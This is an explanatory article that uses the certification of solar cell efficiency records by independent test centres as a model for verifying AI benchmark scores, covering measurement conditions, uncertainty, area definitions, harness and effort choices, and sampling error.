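# Solar Cell Efficiency Certification as a Model for Verifying AI Benchmark Records

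## What counts as a record for a solar cell and for an AI model?

A solar cell is a device, usually a thin slice of silicon, that turns light directly into electricity. Its efficiency is the electrical power it delivers divided by the power of the light that falls on it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Both figures are usually percentages, and in both fields the highest so far counts as a record.

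A recognised test centre must measure a solar cell before the "Solar cell efficiency tables" list it as a record. Martin Green, of the University of New South Wales in Australia, and an international group of colleagues have published the tables twice a year since 1993. AI companies, by contrast, usually run the benchmarks on their own models and announce the scores on the day they release the model.

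### Efficiency at standard test conditions

A solar cell's efficiency depends on its temperature and the light it receives. Sunlight changes in strength and colour with the hour, the weather and the season, and every cell converts some wavelengths more efficiently than others. A silicon cell also loses voltage as it warms. Two laboratories that measured the same cell outdoors on different days would therefore get different figures, even if neither made a mistake.

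So the field settled on one set of laboratory conditions, called standard test conditions, which fix the spectrum of the light, its intensity (1000 watts per square metre) and the temperature of the cell (25 °C). The spectrum is called AM1.5, for "air mass 1.5", because it approximates sunlight that has passed through one and a half times as much air as it would with the sun directly overhead. These conditions are a convention and can change. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Version 33 updated the listed results to fit a new international reference spectrum, so a listed efficiency could change even if the cell did not.

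To get the efficiency, a laboratory needs the most power the cell can deliver. Power is voltage times current, and a cell trades one against the other depending on what it has to drive. The laboratory therefore steps through the whole range, from nothing connected to a dead short circuit, and records the current at each voltage. Three numbers summarise the resulting curve:

- **Open-circuit voltage (Voc)** is the voltage across the terminals when nothing connects them and no current flows. It is the highest voltage the cell reaches under that light.
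- **Short-circuit current density (Jsc)** is the current that flows when a wire of negligible resistance joins the terminals, divided by the cell's area. The voltage is then zero.
- **Fill factor (FF)** is the greatest power per unit of area that the cell delivers anywhere on the curve, divided by Voc × Jsc. No cell reaches its highest voltage and its highest current at once, so the fill factor is always below 100%.

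The efficiency follows directly:

efficiency = (Voc × Jsc × FF) ÷ power of the incoming light per unit of area

Take the best silicon cell in Version 66. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi made it, and the Institute for Solar Energy Research (ISFH), a German test centre, measured it in January 2025. Green and colleagues list a voltage of 0.7449 V, a current density of 42.64 mA/cm² and a fill factor of 87.5%:

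0.7449 V × 42.64 mA/cm² × 0.875 ≈ 27.8 mW/cm²

An intensity of 1000 W/m² equals 100 mW/cm², so the cell turns 27.8% of the light into electricity. Over its measured area of 133.63 cm², it produces about 3.7 watts of electricity from 13.4 watts of light.

Anyone can repeat the multiplication for other rows, and the parts show where an efficiency comes from:

| Cell in Version 66 | Voc (V) | Jsc (mA/cm²) | Fill factor | Efficiency |
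|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystalline silicon | 0.7449 | 42.64 | 87.5% | 27.8% |
| Gallium arsenide, thin film | 1.1272 | 29.78 | 86.7% | 29.1% |
| Perovskite | 1.203 | 27.13 | 82.3% | 26.9% |

Gallium arsenide and perovskite (a family of crystals that researchers hope will be cheap to make) do not absorb some of the infrared light that silicon does, so they produce less current, but they make up for it with higher voltage. If the three parts of an entry did not multiply out to its efficiency, a reader would know the entry contained an error. A benchmark score cannot be checked this way, because it does not break down into physical quantities that someone can measure separately.

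The tables also give an uncertainty, which for the LONGi cell is ±0.4 percentage points, more than the recent steps between records. According to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance*, Version 67 added a LONGi cell of 27.9% and Version 68, in 2026, added one of 28.1%. Both newer figures fall within the older cell's uncertainty range of 27.4% to 28.2%. The ranking may still be more reliable than it looks, at least between cells measured at the same test centre (ISFH measured the 27.9% cell as well). An error in a laboratory's reference equipment shifts all its readings in the same direction, so it largely cancels when two of them are compared.

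The 27.8% figure is for the designated area, the part of the cell that a mask leaves open during measurement. The best silicon figure in Version 66 for total area, meaning a whole cell measured without a mask, was 27.4%, from a different LONGi cell.

### How a benchmark score comes about

OpenAI's launch of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 makes a convenient example, because the company published detailed footnotes along with its scores. (The company has already presented a successor, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.) One line of the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at graduate level. To produce a figure like that, somebody has to:

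1. choose the tasks, here 198 questions with four possible answers each;
2. put them to the model through a harness, the software, prompts, tools and limits through which a model takes a benchmark (for a multiple-choice test it can be little more than a line of instructions);
3. decide how many attempts the model gets at each question;
4. grade the answers, here by comparing a letter with the answer key;
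5. average the marks.

In a single pass, 190 right answers out of 198 make 96.0%. The line's other figures don't match a whole number of right answers. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has 94.6%, but 187 right answers would make 94.4% and 188 would make 94.9%. Presumably its figure is an average of several passes through the set.

Testers have little room for judgment in a multiple-choice benchmark, but far more in one where the model works as an agent, meaning it runs programs, looks at the results and tries again, sometimes for most of an hour. The launch page shows how many decisions go into a single percentage on such a benchmark.

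An AI benchmark score depends partly on the tester's choices, most obviously the harness, which is the software that runs the model on the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through its own harness with two changed settings and got 99.9%. On FrontierCode, which tests whether code is good enough to merge into a real project, the company added instructions to the prompt, including one to avoid creating excessive test files. OpenAI says that the settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3 and that nobody optimised the added prompt for FrontierCode. Both claims may well be true, but another tester would still have faced the same choices and could reasonably have made different ones.

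Effort is a setting for how much computation the model spends on a problem before it answers. OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort", so each one is the best of several results. More effort does not always raise the score. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored lower at the top setting than one step below it when the company tested it on a newer version of FrontierCode. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported this result from the company's documentation. The top setting cost $44.70 per task, against $6.72 at the cheaper "High". When Anthropic compared its model with Google's on that benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at the second-highest setting and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. An unknown part of that gap comes from the difference in effort.

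The number of attempts can matter even more. SRE-Bench asks a model to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every task were equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and its attempts were independent, it would solve 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%, within four attempts. The actual figure is far lower, so there must be a block of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol fails nearly every time, which can't be seen from the one-attempt score alone.

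Grading is simple when there is an answer key, but many newer tasks have none, and another AI model grades the answers. For HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, and adjusted the scores for length. The grading method can also change which model ranks higher. Franzen noted that on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Claude Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher, 1,800 to 1,785, when the graders compared answers head to head.

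An AI benchmark score also depends on which version of the model was tested. OpenAI ran some of its cybersecurity benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards in the public version. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on an earlier Anthropic model, objected that a score taken without safety classifiers (programs that block risky requests) describes a version the public can't reach, and that a score taken with them describes a version the developer can change at any time by retuning them. Neither choice is right for everyone, because someone worried about what a stolen model could do wants the score without safeguards, while a paying customer wants the score with them.

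A tester also decides which parts of a benchmark to run. For OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer, OpenAI ran only the tasks that work without internet access and gave credit for partly finished tasks.

### The error that comes from counting questions

A score on 198 questions depends partly on which 198 the authors happened to write. Suppose that a model would correctly answer a share p of all the questions of some kind, and that the n questions in the benchmark are a random sample of them, each with a right or a wrong answer. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score, is then

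standard error = √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

For a model that scores 85% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so the result is consistent with a true share from 80% to 90%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Reducing it to half a percentage point would take about 5,100 questions.

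Near the top of the scale, the standard error shrinks, but so do the gaps between models. At a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 1.4 points. The six models in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. The runner-up, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, trails GPT-6 Astra by 0.7 points, which is between one and two questions. That gap is half the standard error, so it is weak evidence of a real lead.

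The formula is only a rough guide. All the models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers every score together, much as a faulty reference lamp shifts the measurement of every cell in a laboratory. Comparing models question by question can therefore detect smaller differences than the formula suggests, but this requires the individual answers, and a launch table has only totals. Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers but not the effect of which questions were chosen.

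Picking the best of several results biases the score upward. Suppose a model's true score is 85% at each of five effort settings, and a tester publishes the highest of the five results. If the five chance errors were independent, the published score would be too high by 1.16 standard errors on average, or about 3 points on a test of 198 questions. In practice the settings share the same questions, so the excess is smaller, but not zero.

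Developers vary in how much of this they report. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has no ± beside its scores. For Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, Anthropic gave a standard error on at least one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI software, put that error at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model. On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7% in Anthropic's setup and 21.4% in OpenAI's table. The 3.3-point gap is smaller than the standard error, so it could come from chance as well as from the harness. Audits also found that many widely used benchmarks come with no reporting of statistical significance, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field.

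Adding questions to a benchmark does not remove an error that all the questions share. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score while the standard error stays small.

### Who announces the number, and who relies on it

Green and colleagues call independent measurement by a recognised test centre the most important criterion for entry into their tables. A few entries carry the footnote "Not measured at an external laboratory". One is an indium phosphide cell that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, itself a recognised test centre, both made and measured.

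Some AI models do get independent tests at release. The testing firm Artificial Analysis published its own results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, when the model was released. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. But developers don't have to wait for such a test, and the first numbers most people see are the company's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's latest pair of models. By Franzen's count, one or the other led on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's own comparison, and several of those lines had no score for Google's rival model. Stanford HAI warns that nonstandard prompting makes comparisons between models unreliable, and that some models have done worse in independent tests than their developers reported.

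Researchers use the solar tables to see which records they have to beat. The citation database Scopus lists 394 citations for the 2025 edition by Green and colleagues. Manufacturers use the tables for publicity. LONGi (2026), for example, advertised its entries in Version 68 and stressed that the tables accept only independently certified records.

Benchmark scores have a wider and more hurried audience. Within an hour of Anthropic's announcement, Franzen wrote for businesses choosing a model to buy, with little information beyond the company's own figures. Analysts use the scores to judge how fast the technology is advancing, and according to Stanford HAI, much of the measurement of technical progress in AI still relies on them. Developers also need them for safety decisions. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, and ran benchmarks to measure how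 well the model could turn software flaws into working attacks. The released version refuses to write such attacks.

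## How does a solar cell record get certified?

A company that believes it has made a record solar cell sends the cell to a test centre. The centre measures it, and the compilers of the efficiency tables then decide whether to include the result in their next edition.

Martin Green, whose university makes solar cells, started the solar cell efficiency tables with Keith Emery, who measured cells for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). NREL's *Solar Cell Efficiency Table Guide* records that the first edition filled five pages in the first issue of the journal *Progress in Photovoltaics*. Green and colleagues still say the tables are meant to sum up the state of the art and to get researchers into the habit of having outsiders confirm their results and of reporting them in a standard form.

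The compilers publish a list of the laboratories they trust. In *Solar cell efficiency tables (Version 61)*, Green, Dunlop and colleagues named eight test centres: two each in Germany and Japan, and one each in Australia, China, Italy and the United States. The list also states what each centre is competent to measure. The Australian centre, for example, is listed only for perovskite and thin-film cells. Green, Dunlop and colleagues added Newport, a commercial laboratory in Utah, in *Solar cell efficiency tables (version 62)*. The compilers can consider results from other laboratories case by case if those laboratories hold the general international accreditation for testing laboratories and take part in round robins (in which several laboratories measure the same device and compare results) on similar cells.

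### What the test centre does with the cell

The whole measurement can take a few weeks, according to NREL. Efficiency is power per unit of area, so any error in the area causes a proportional error in the efficiency. Test centres typically keep the uncertainty of the area below 0.5%, which is harder for small cells. An error of 0.01 mm in each side of a square cell changes the area by 0.2% if the cell is 1 cm², but by 0.9% if it is 0.05 cm².

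No lamp reproduces the standard spectrum exactly, so the test centre next adjusts the lamp's brightness using a reference cell whose current under that spectrum it already knows. This works without correction only if the new cell responds to each colour in the same way as the reference cell.

Suppose a silicon reference cell should deliver 42 mA/cm², of which 15 come from infrared light that a perovskite cell can't use. Under a lamp whose infrared is 20% too weak, the reference cell delivers only 39. The operator turns the lamp up by 42/39, or about 8%, to bring the reference cell back to 42. Since the missing infrared didn't affect the perovskite cell, it now gets 8% too much usable light, and a cell with a true efficiency of 26.9% measures about 29%.

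To correct for this, the test centre needs the lamp's spectrum and the external quantum efficiency (EQE) of both cells, meaning the share of incoming photons of each wavelength that a cell turns into collected electrons. It measures EQE by shining one narrow band of wavelengths at a time on the cell. The same curve provides a second route to the short-circuit current density:

Jsc = q × the sum over all wavelengths of (EQE × photons arriving per second per unit of area)

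Here q is the charge of an electron, and the photon numbers come from the standard spectrum. If this current disagrees with the one measured under the lamp, at least one of the measurements is wrong.

Multijunction cells, which stack several layers that absorb different colours, need more care to test. The layers usually share one circuit, so the layer that produces the least current limits the others, and a lamp that is too strong in one colour changes the balance between them. Standards measure this with a matching factor, Z, which is 1.00 when the lamp has the same effect on a layer as the standard spectrum. The standards allow Z to differ from 1.00 by up to 0.03, but in Version 62, Green and colleagues reported that the test centres had agreed to accept only results within 0.01 for the tables.

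The test centre then connects the cell and records its current–voltage curve. On large silicon cells, the result depends on where the probes are placed. Metal strips called busbars carry the current out of the cell. In a finished panel, soldered ribbons or wires carry much of that current, so a bare cell has resistance during the test that it won't have in use. Probes can be arranged to exclude that resistance, but there is no explicit standard for doing so. The compilers therefore print a code for the method beside each large silicon cell. The codes for LONGi's 27.8% cell indicate "busbar resistance neglecting" contacts and a highly reflective plate underneath, which sends light that has passed through the cell back into it.

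Independent measurement alone doesn't guarantee correct probing. In *Solar cell efficiency tables (Version 64)*, Green, Dunlop and colleagues warned that incorrect probing seemed to have inflated many recent results published elsewhere, including some independent measurements. They added an appendix on how to probe cells correctly.

Finally, the test centre calculates the measurement's uncertainty from its equipment and procedure, and uses round robins to check that the figure is realistic. The uncertainty varies by type of cell. It is ±0.4 points for LONGi's 27.8% cell, or 1.4% of the value, and ±0.8 points for the 26.9% perovskite cell, or 3%. Someone who knows the method but did not take the measurement must also review the data, according to Dean Levi of NREL, whom Dodgson interviewed in *Solar efficiency chart*.

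The result then goes to the compilers. According to Emery in Solar Daily's *Claims for solar cell efficiency put to test at NREL* (2016), everybody submits results, the group argues about them by email, and all the authors (five then, eight now) have to agree on what goes in. They print every change from the previous edition in bold. They have also published EQE curves where possible since Version 36, and current–voltage curves since Version 38. Some of the EQE curves are scaled to their own peak, so a reader can see their shape but can't calculate a current from them.

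### Which area counts

A cell's power is a physical fact, but its efficiency also depends on which area the power is divided by. Green and colleagues accept three definitions:

| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Total area | The whole cell, including any glass sheet it is attached to; for a module, the frame too |
| Aperture area | A part of the device that still contains all essential components, such as the busbars and the connections between cells |
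| Designated area | A part of the device that leaves out some of the contacts |

Total area is preferred. For the other two area definitions, a mask normally covers everything outside the chosen part of the cell. The test centre can omit the mask if it is satisfied that light falling outside that part produces no response.

They do not accept "active area", which counts only the parts of the cell that generate current. If metal lines shade 3% of a cell, subtracting them from the area raises the calculated efficiency from 27.0% to 27.8% without any change to the cell. A mask must also have a single opening of simple shape, such as a square or a circle, because one with many openings could cover the metal lines and leave only the active area exposed.

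To qualify for a record, a cell in unconcentrated sunlight must also have an area of at least 1 cm², and a module (a panel of connected cells) must have at least 800 cm². Smaller devices can still appear as "notable exceptions", a category for interesting results that do not qualify as records. Since Version 66, cells in this category have needed at least 0.05 cm².

The 1 cm² rule exists mainly because government research programmes generally set their efficiency targets for cells of at least that size. The rule also affects the reported efficiencies, because very small cells tend to perform better. In Version 61, the best small perovskite cell reached 25.7%, against 23.7% for the best one of at least 1 cm². By Version 66 the gap had shrunk from 2.0 points to 0.4 (27.3% against 26.9%), which Green and colleagues called striking. In that time, the best cell of at least 1 cm² gained 3.2 points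 and the best small cell only 1.6, so the small-cell records alone would have shown only half of the larger cells' progress. Version 68 includes an even smaller perovskite cell from Hainan University, with an area of 0.05 cm² and an efficiency of 28.0%. Green told pv magazine that it nearly matches the best silicon cells, although it is more than 2,500 times smaller.

The compilers apply the minimum areas somewhat flexibly. They count a gallium arsenide cell of 0.998 cm² as a record, but list a 0.899 cm² cell made of copper, indium, gallium and selenium, which was "only slightly too small", as a notable exception. They also list two Sharp modules of 775 and 778 cm² as notable exceptions. The most efficient cell in the tables has an area of 0.0452 cm², even though the stated minimum for its category, cells for concentrated sunlight, is above 0.05 cm².

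### LONGi's masked and unmasked cells

The best way to see what a definition does is to follow one line of the tables over several editions. These are the highest efficiencies listed for ordinary crystalline silicon cells, split by whether a mask covered part of the cell:

| Edition | Best masked cell | Best whole cell |
|---|---|---|
| Version 61 (2023) | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| Version 64 (2024) | 27.3% | 26.8% |
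| Version 65 (2025) | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| Version 66 (2025) | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Version 68 (2026) | 28.1% | 27.8% |

LONGi made all of these cells except the 26.7% one, which came from the Japanese company Kaneka. The overall record rose steadily from 26.8% to 28.1%, but it switched from a whole cell to a masked cell in Version 64, back to a whole cell in Version 65, and to a masked cell again in Version 66. Green presented the rise from 27.3% to 27.4% to pv magazine as progress in one of the most important entries. That rise is small compared with the uncertainty of ±0.4, but the real improvement was probably larger than 0.1 points because the 27.3% cell had its edges masked and the 27.4% cell did not.

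The edges matter because electrons freed by light near the edge of a silicon cell are more likely to be lost before the contacts collect them. For example, a square cell 12 cm across might convert 28% of the light everywhere except in a 2 mm strip along its edges, where it converts 20%. The strip makes up 6.6% of the area, so the whole cell converts 27.5%. In theory, masking the strip raises the measured efficiency to 28%.

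Masked and whole-cell figures measure different things. In Version 66, Green and colleagues kept LONGi's 27.4% whole-cell result beside the new masked record of 27.8% because it represented "actual rather than potential efficiency". They also decided that only total-area results would count from then on for the best large cells (above 150 cm²) made with each competing commercial silicon technology, which are listed among the notable exceptions. Some technologies have greater edge losses than others, and a mask hides that difference.

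The new rule removed LONGi's 27.3% cell, which had been the overall silicon record a year earlier, although nobody had found anything wrong with the measurement. The rule also excluded new 26.7% and 27.1% cells from the Chinese manufacturer Jinko Solar, both measured by the German test centre ISFH. A 26.4% Jinko cell qualified because it was measured whole.

Version 68, published in the journal *Joule* in July 2026, gives both kinds of figure for the overall record, 28.1% for a 140 cm² LONGi cell with masked edges and 27.8% for a different LONGi cell without a mask. The 0.3-point gap does not measure the effect of the mask, because the cells are different. Green told pv magazine that masking is routine for other types of cell, and sometimes essential for an accurate result, so a masked silicon cell is easier to compare with them. For modules, he said, masking also means that a manufacturer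 doesn't have to skimp on the frame or the insulating border to set a record. He said whole-cell figures make more sense for comparing silicon cells with each other.

Reports outside the tables tend to omit this distinction. LONGi announced the same two results as 27.8% and 28.13% and called the second a world record, without mentioning the mask. The second decimal place also implies too much precision, given that LONGi's earlier records carry an uncertainty of ±0.4 points.

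### Who compiles the tables, and who measures their own cells

The same eight people compiled Version 66 and the next edition, *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 67)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026). Five work for institutions that run test centres: NREL, ISFH, the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and the European Commission's research centre in Italy. The other three, including Green, are at the University of New South Wales. All of these institutions except the Commission's centre also have their own cells in the tables.

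This matters most for the notable exceptions, because the compilers choose them by vote. In Version 66's main table of these exceptions, 4 of the 13 entries came wholly or partly from the compilers' own institutions: two from New South Wales and one each from Fraunhofer and ISFH. The vote decides who gets the publicity but doesn't affect a cell's efficiency. Readers can also suggest candidates, and Green and colleagues add any that meet the guidelines to the voting list.

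A more serious problem is that some institutions measure their own cells, which is an exception to the compilers' main rule. The footnote "Not measured at an external laboratory" marks 4 of the 22 entries in the main table of Version 66, and 6 of the 8 record cells in the table for concentrated sunlight. Fraunhofer both made and measured one of those 6, which at 47.6% is the most efficient cell of any kind in the tables.

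Emery told Solar Daily that a "firewall" separated the group that measured cells at NREL from the people who made them, so the makers had no say in what counted as a record. Levi told Dodgson that none of the groups that test cells also make them. He added that when a recognised laboratory's own cell sets a record, the compilers generally use another recognised laboratory's data if it has measured the cell. This arrangement is much better than having a research group check its own work, but NREL's testers and cell makers answer to the same institution, and Emery noted that NREL likes to hold records.

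By 2016, records above 40% were arriving every few months, and Emery wanted several laboratories to measure any cell above 45%. He said that even the difference between a 45% cell and a 48% cell lay within the error bars. Version 66 lists two later cells above 45%, at 47.1% and 47.6%, each with an uncertainty of ±2.6 points. The tables name only the maker's own test centre for both, so they don't show whether a second laboratory measured either cell.

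### Errors in the tables and limits of an entry

The compilers make mistakes and correct them in print. In Version 66, Green and colleagues reported that the previous edition had given wrong parameters for a cell made of copper, zinc, tin and sulphur. They also admitted that a 25.9% silicon cell listed by total area had been measured with a mask. In Version 62, they added a dye-based cell they had overlooked, more than two years after it was measured.

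Readers can look for further errors themselves, since voltage, current density and fill factor have to multiply out to the efficiency. For the 35 entries in the two main tables of single-junction devices in Version 66, they do so to within 0.1 points in 32 cases. The other three do not:

| Entry in Version 66 | Listed efficiency | Voc × Jsc × fill factor |
|---|---|---|
| Copper-zinc-tin cell with sulphur and selenium, 1.1 cm² | 14.1% | 15.2% |
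| Microcrystalline silicon | 11.9% | 12.3% |
| Perovskite, 0.1 cm² | 27.3% | 27.0% |

Changing a single digit would fix each of them. For example, a fill factor of 64.7% instead of 69.7% would give the first cell its 14.1%. So these are most likely typing errors in the component figures, and the efficiencies may well be right. But the microcrystalline silicon entry has had the same figures since at least Version 61, two and a half years earlier, so publishing enough detail to check the entry was apparently not enough to get it corrected.

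The tables also give little information about how long a cell keeps its efficiency. All three perovskite entries in the main table carry the footnote "Initial performance", and the small 27.3% cell carries "Stability not investigated". Perovskite cells have a history of degrading in air. In 2016, Emery described early samples that were worse every time his group looked at them, although newer ones lasted several weeks on the shelf. The amorphous silicon cell in the main table spent 1,000 hours under full light at 50 °C before it was measured. Its efficiency is listed in the same column as those of the fresh perovskite cells, and only the footnotes show the difference.

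### The NREL chart

Many people know solar records from a different source, the chart of best research cells from NREL (now NLR). The chart plots successive records for each type of cell, in some cases from the mid-1970s, while the efficiency tables show only the records that stand at the time of each edition.

The chart and the tables draw on much the same measurements, but NREL can update the chart more often and includes more categories. When Levi spoke to Dodgson, a measurement could go on the chart only if NREL, Fraunhofer or AIST had performed or confirmed it. Emery could add a new record to the chart after questioning the laboratory that had measured it, but he had to convince his co-authors before adding one to the tables. He told Solar Daily that a record he thought deserving did not necessarily get into the tables.

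NREL also publishes the data behind the chart as a spreadsheet, with columns that check whether the parts of each entry multiply out to its efficiency. The spreadsheet also accounts for the 2008 change of reference spectrum, which shifted most efficiencies by about 1% of their value. Where the efficiency tables gave a recalculated result, it shows the old and new figures side by side. For older records that nobody had recalculated, NREL multiplied the efficiency by 1.01 for silicon and 1.02 for cadmium telluride. These corrections are rough, but without them a line on the chart could jump in 2008 even though no cell had improved. Some of the records, especially early ones, never appeared in the efficiency tables.

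### Why laboratories comply

No law requires a company to have a record certified. Emery told Solar Daily that test centres have "exactly zero enforcement". He credited the system's success to peer pressure in a very sceptical field, where other researchers don't believe a result until an independent laboratory has measured it. They have a practical reason to wait, since most of the mistakes a researcher can make raise the measured efficiency.

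According to Levi, nearly all the scientific journals in the field have published editorials that suggest or require measurement by a recognised independent laboratory. A university group may therefore find it hard to publish an uncertified record, and such groups need a leading position to get research money.

Manufacturers have a more direct stake in the measurement because they sell panels by the watt, as measured at standard test conditions. Levi gave Dodgson the example of a company that sells a gigawatt of panels a year at $0.50 per watt, for revenue of $500 million. An error of 1% in the measured efficiency would be worth $5 million. Buyers therefore have good reason to want someone other than the manufacturer to measure the panels. Manufacturers can also use a place in the tables as advertising.

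Certification is easier because record cells go through the same measurement process as ordinary samples. In 2016, NREL was measuring about 4,000 samples a year, and only about one a month arrived with a claim to a record. Most came from researchers who wanted a reliable measurement. More than once, Emery's group learned only later that an ordinary sample had set a record. A laboratory that already sends its cells to a test centre for routine measurement has little extra to do when one of them sets a record.

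Researchers still look for an advantage. Asked whether anyone had tried to cheat, Levi estimated that 99% of researchers are honest, but said that experienced ones use every tool they have, because many small details of a device's setup can raise or lower the result. The rules on masks, areas and contacts exist largely to limit the effect of those details.

Emery and Levi both worked for a test centre, so they had an interest in describing the system as a success. Neither gave figures on how many claimed records never reach an independent laboratory. But their explanation fits how companies behave. The compilers' only sanction is to leave a result out, and manufacturers as large as LONGi and Jinko still send in their cells, even though a rule change can remove a former record within a year.

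## What did independent measurement correct in photovoltaics?

Organic solar cells turn light into electricity with carbon-based materials, often plastics. In the mid-2000s, groups working on them announced a series of records based on their own measurements, although independent testing was already customary for every other type of cell. Keith Emery, who tested cells at NREL, said in Live Science's *Solar Power Technology Claims Misleading*, "They claim 6 percent, but we think it's 3 percent." Some of the data he had reviewed violated known physical laws.

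In 2007, Emery and about 20 other scientists signed "The value of values", a letter in the magazine *Materials Today* asking for independent verification of claimed records. Gilles Dennler, who wrote the letter, worked for Konarka, a company developing organic cells, and complained that researchers were outdoing one another's claims almost every month. Another signatory, Mike McGehee of Stanford University, thought the exaggeration was only about 10%, maybe 20%. In Greentech Media's *Does Going Organic Require Exaggeration?* he blamed most of it on small measurement mistakes by graduate students. NREL had certified an organic cell at 5.4% that August, so claims near 6% cannot all have been twice the true efficiency. McGehee also had a practical reason to sign, since funders might penalise honest groups whose figures looked low beside inflated ones.

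### How to check a current without the cell

Emery and McGehee were estimating. A reader without the cells could get a firmer answer by applying the test centres' cross-check to the published data. The current calculated from a cell's external quantum efficiency (EQE) should roughly equal the current measured under the lamp. The narrow beam used to measure EQE normally lands well inside the cell, so a mistake about the cell's area affects the lamp figure but not the EQE figure.

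Setting the EQE to 100% gives an upper limit on the current density any material can deliver. *Reporting solar cell efficiencies in Solar Energy Materials and Solar Cells* (Smestad, Krebs and colleagues, 2008) tabulates these limits. A material that absorbs light up to 650 nm can deliver at most 16.8 mA/cm². The limit rises to 27.2 mA/cm² for absorption up to 800 nm and to 43.4 mA/cm² for absorption up to 1100 nm, roughly where silicon stops absorbing.

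Suppose an organic cell absorbs up to 650 nm and has an EQE of 60% throughout. It should deliver 0.6 × 16.8 mA/cm², or about 10 mA/cm². If its makers report 13 mA/cm², the lamp was too bright, or the area or EQE was wrong. If the lamp or area was at fault, the claimed efficiency would be about 30% too high, because efficiency is proportional to current.

Saliba, Unger and colleagues (2023) report in *A systematic discrepancy between the short circuit current and the integrated quantum efficiency* that researchers have used such mismatches to detect questionable data on organic cells. They also point to evidence that the literature systematically overestimated those cells' performance. Zimmermann and colleagues stated the complaint in the title of a 2014 paper, *Erroneous efficiency reports harm organic solar cell research*.

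Smestad and colleagues listed a missing mask among the common sources of error. Without a mask, a cell can collect light from just outside the area used to calculate its efficiency. If a cell 3 mm square also collects light from a strip 0.15 mm wide around its edge, its current rises by 21%. The same strip around a silicon cell 12 cm square would add only 0.5%. Organic cells were usually tiny, which helps explain their bad record.

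The check doesn't detect errors in the voltage or the fill factor, and a mismatch doesn't show which of the two currents is wrong. The same laboratory usually measures both currents, so a faulty reference detector could shift them together and make the reported efficiency wrong without causing a mismatch.

### What the journals asked for

Smestad and colleagues edited the journal in which their table appeared, and they wrote it partly because some published efficiencies exceeded thermodynamic limits. They also required authors reporting an efficiency above 2.5% to describe how an independent laboratory had verified it. Any outside laboratory able to measure solar cells or light detectors would do. Above 5%, the measurement had to be traceable to a specialist laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Authors who couldn't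 send their cell away could instead verify their equipment with a calibrated cell.

One journal's rules did not stop measurement errors across the field. Four years later, in *The perils of solar cell efficiency measurements*, Snaith (2012) wrote that errors were still frequent, blamed them on "ignorance and negligence", and said that a number of journals had published invalid efficiencies. He thought a few simple precautions would greatly reduce the problem.

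Other publishers chose disclosure instead of compulsory testing. The *Reporting Checklist For Solar Cell Manuscripts* (2016) includes questions about whether authors compared the two currents, used a mask and obtained a certificate, and reviewers can see the answers. But authors can still fill in the form carelessly. In one completed copy, they give the size of their perovskite cells as 0.991 cm² in one answer and the mask's opening as 0.0991 cm² in two others, so one figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. They also omit the requested figure for spectral mismatch, the difference in how the cell responds to the lamp and to standard sunlight.

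Nature Research's *Solar Cells Reporting Summary* (2017) goes further because readers can see it alongside the accepted paper. Researchers use it to report which independent laboratory, if any, confirmed the performance. For one published paper, the answer "No certification" was accepted. This is reasonable for research that doesn't claim a record, since few groups could have every cell certified, but it leaves readers to judge most published efficiencies for themselves.

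### A 4% excess that may be real

Perovskite research developed after these warnings were published. To compare the two currents across the field, Saliba and colleagues used the Perovskite Database, which covers more than 42,000 devices from the literature up to spring 2020. The original papers reported both currents for 5,575 of them. The lamp current was higher in 83% of cases, and by 4% on average after the team excluded the most extreme mismatches.

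Saliba and colleagues think that measurement error, such as researchers slightly overstating their currents, is probably not the main cause of the excess. They argue that random errors should cancel out over thousands of devices. The excess did not shrink over almost a decade in which laboratories presumably improved, and it was about the same for good and poor cells and for different designs. Saliba had also noticed it in 2020 in a small set of externally certified cells. One possible explanation is that perovskites behave differently in the dim light of many EQE measurements than under a full-strength lamp.

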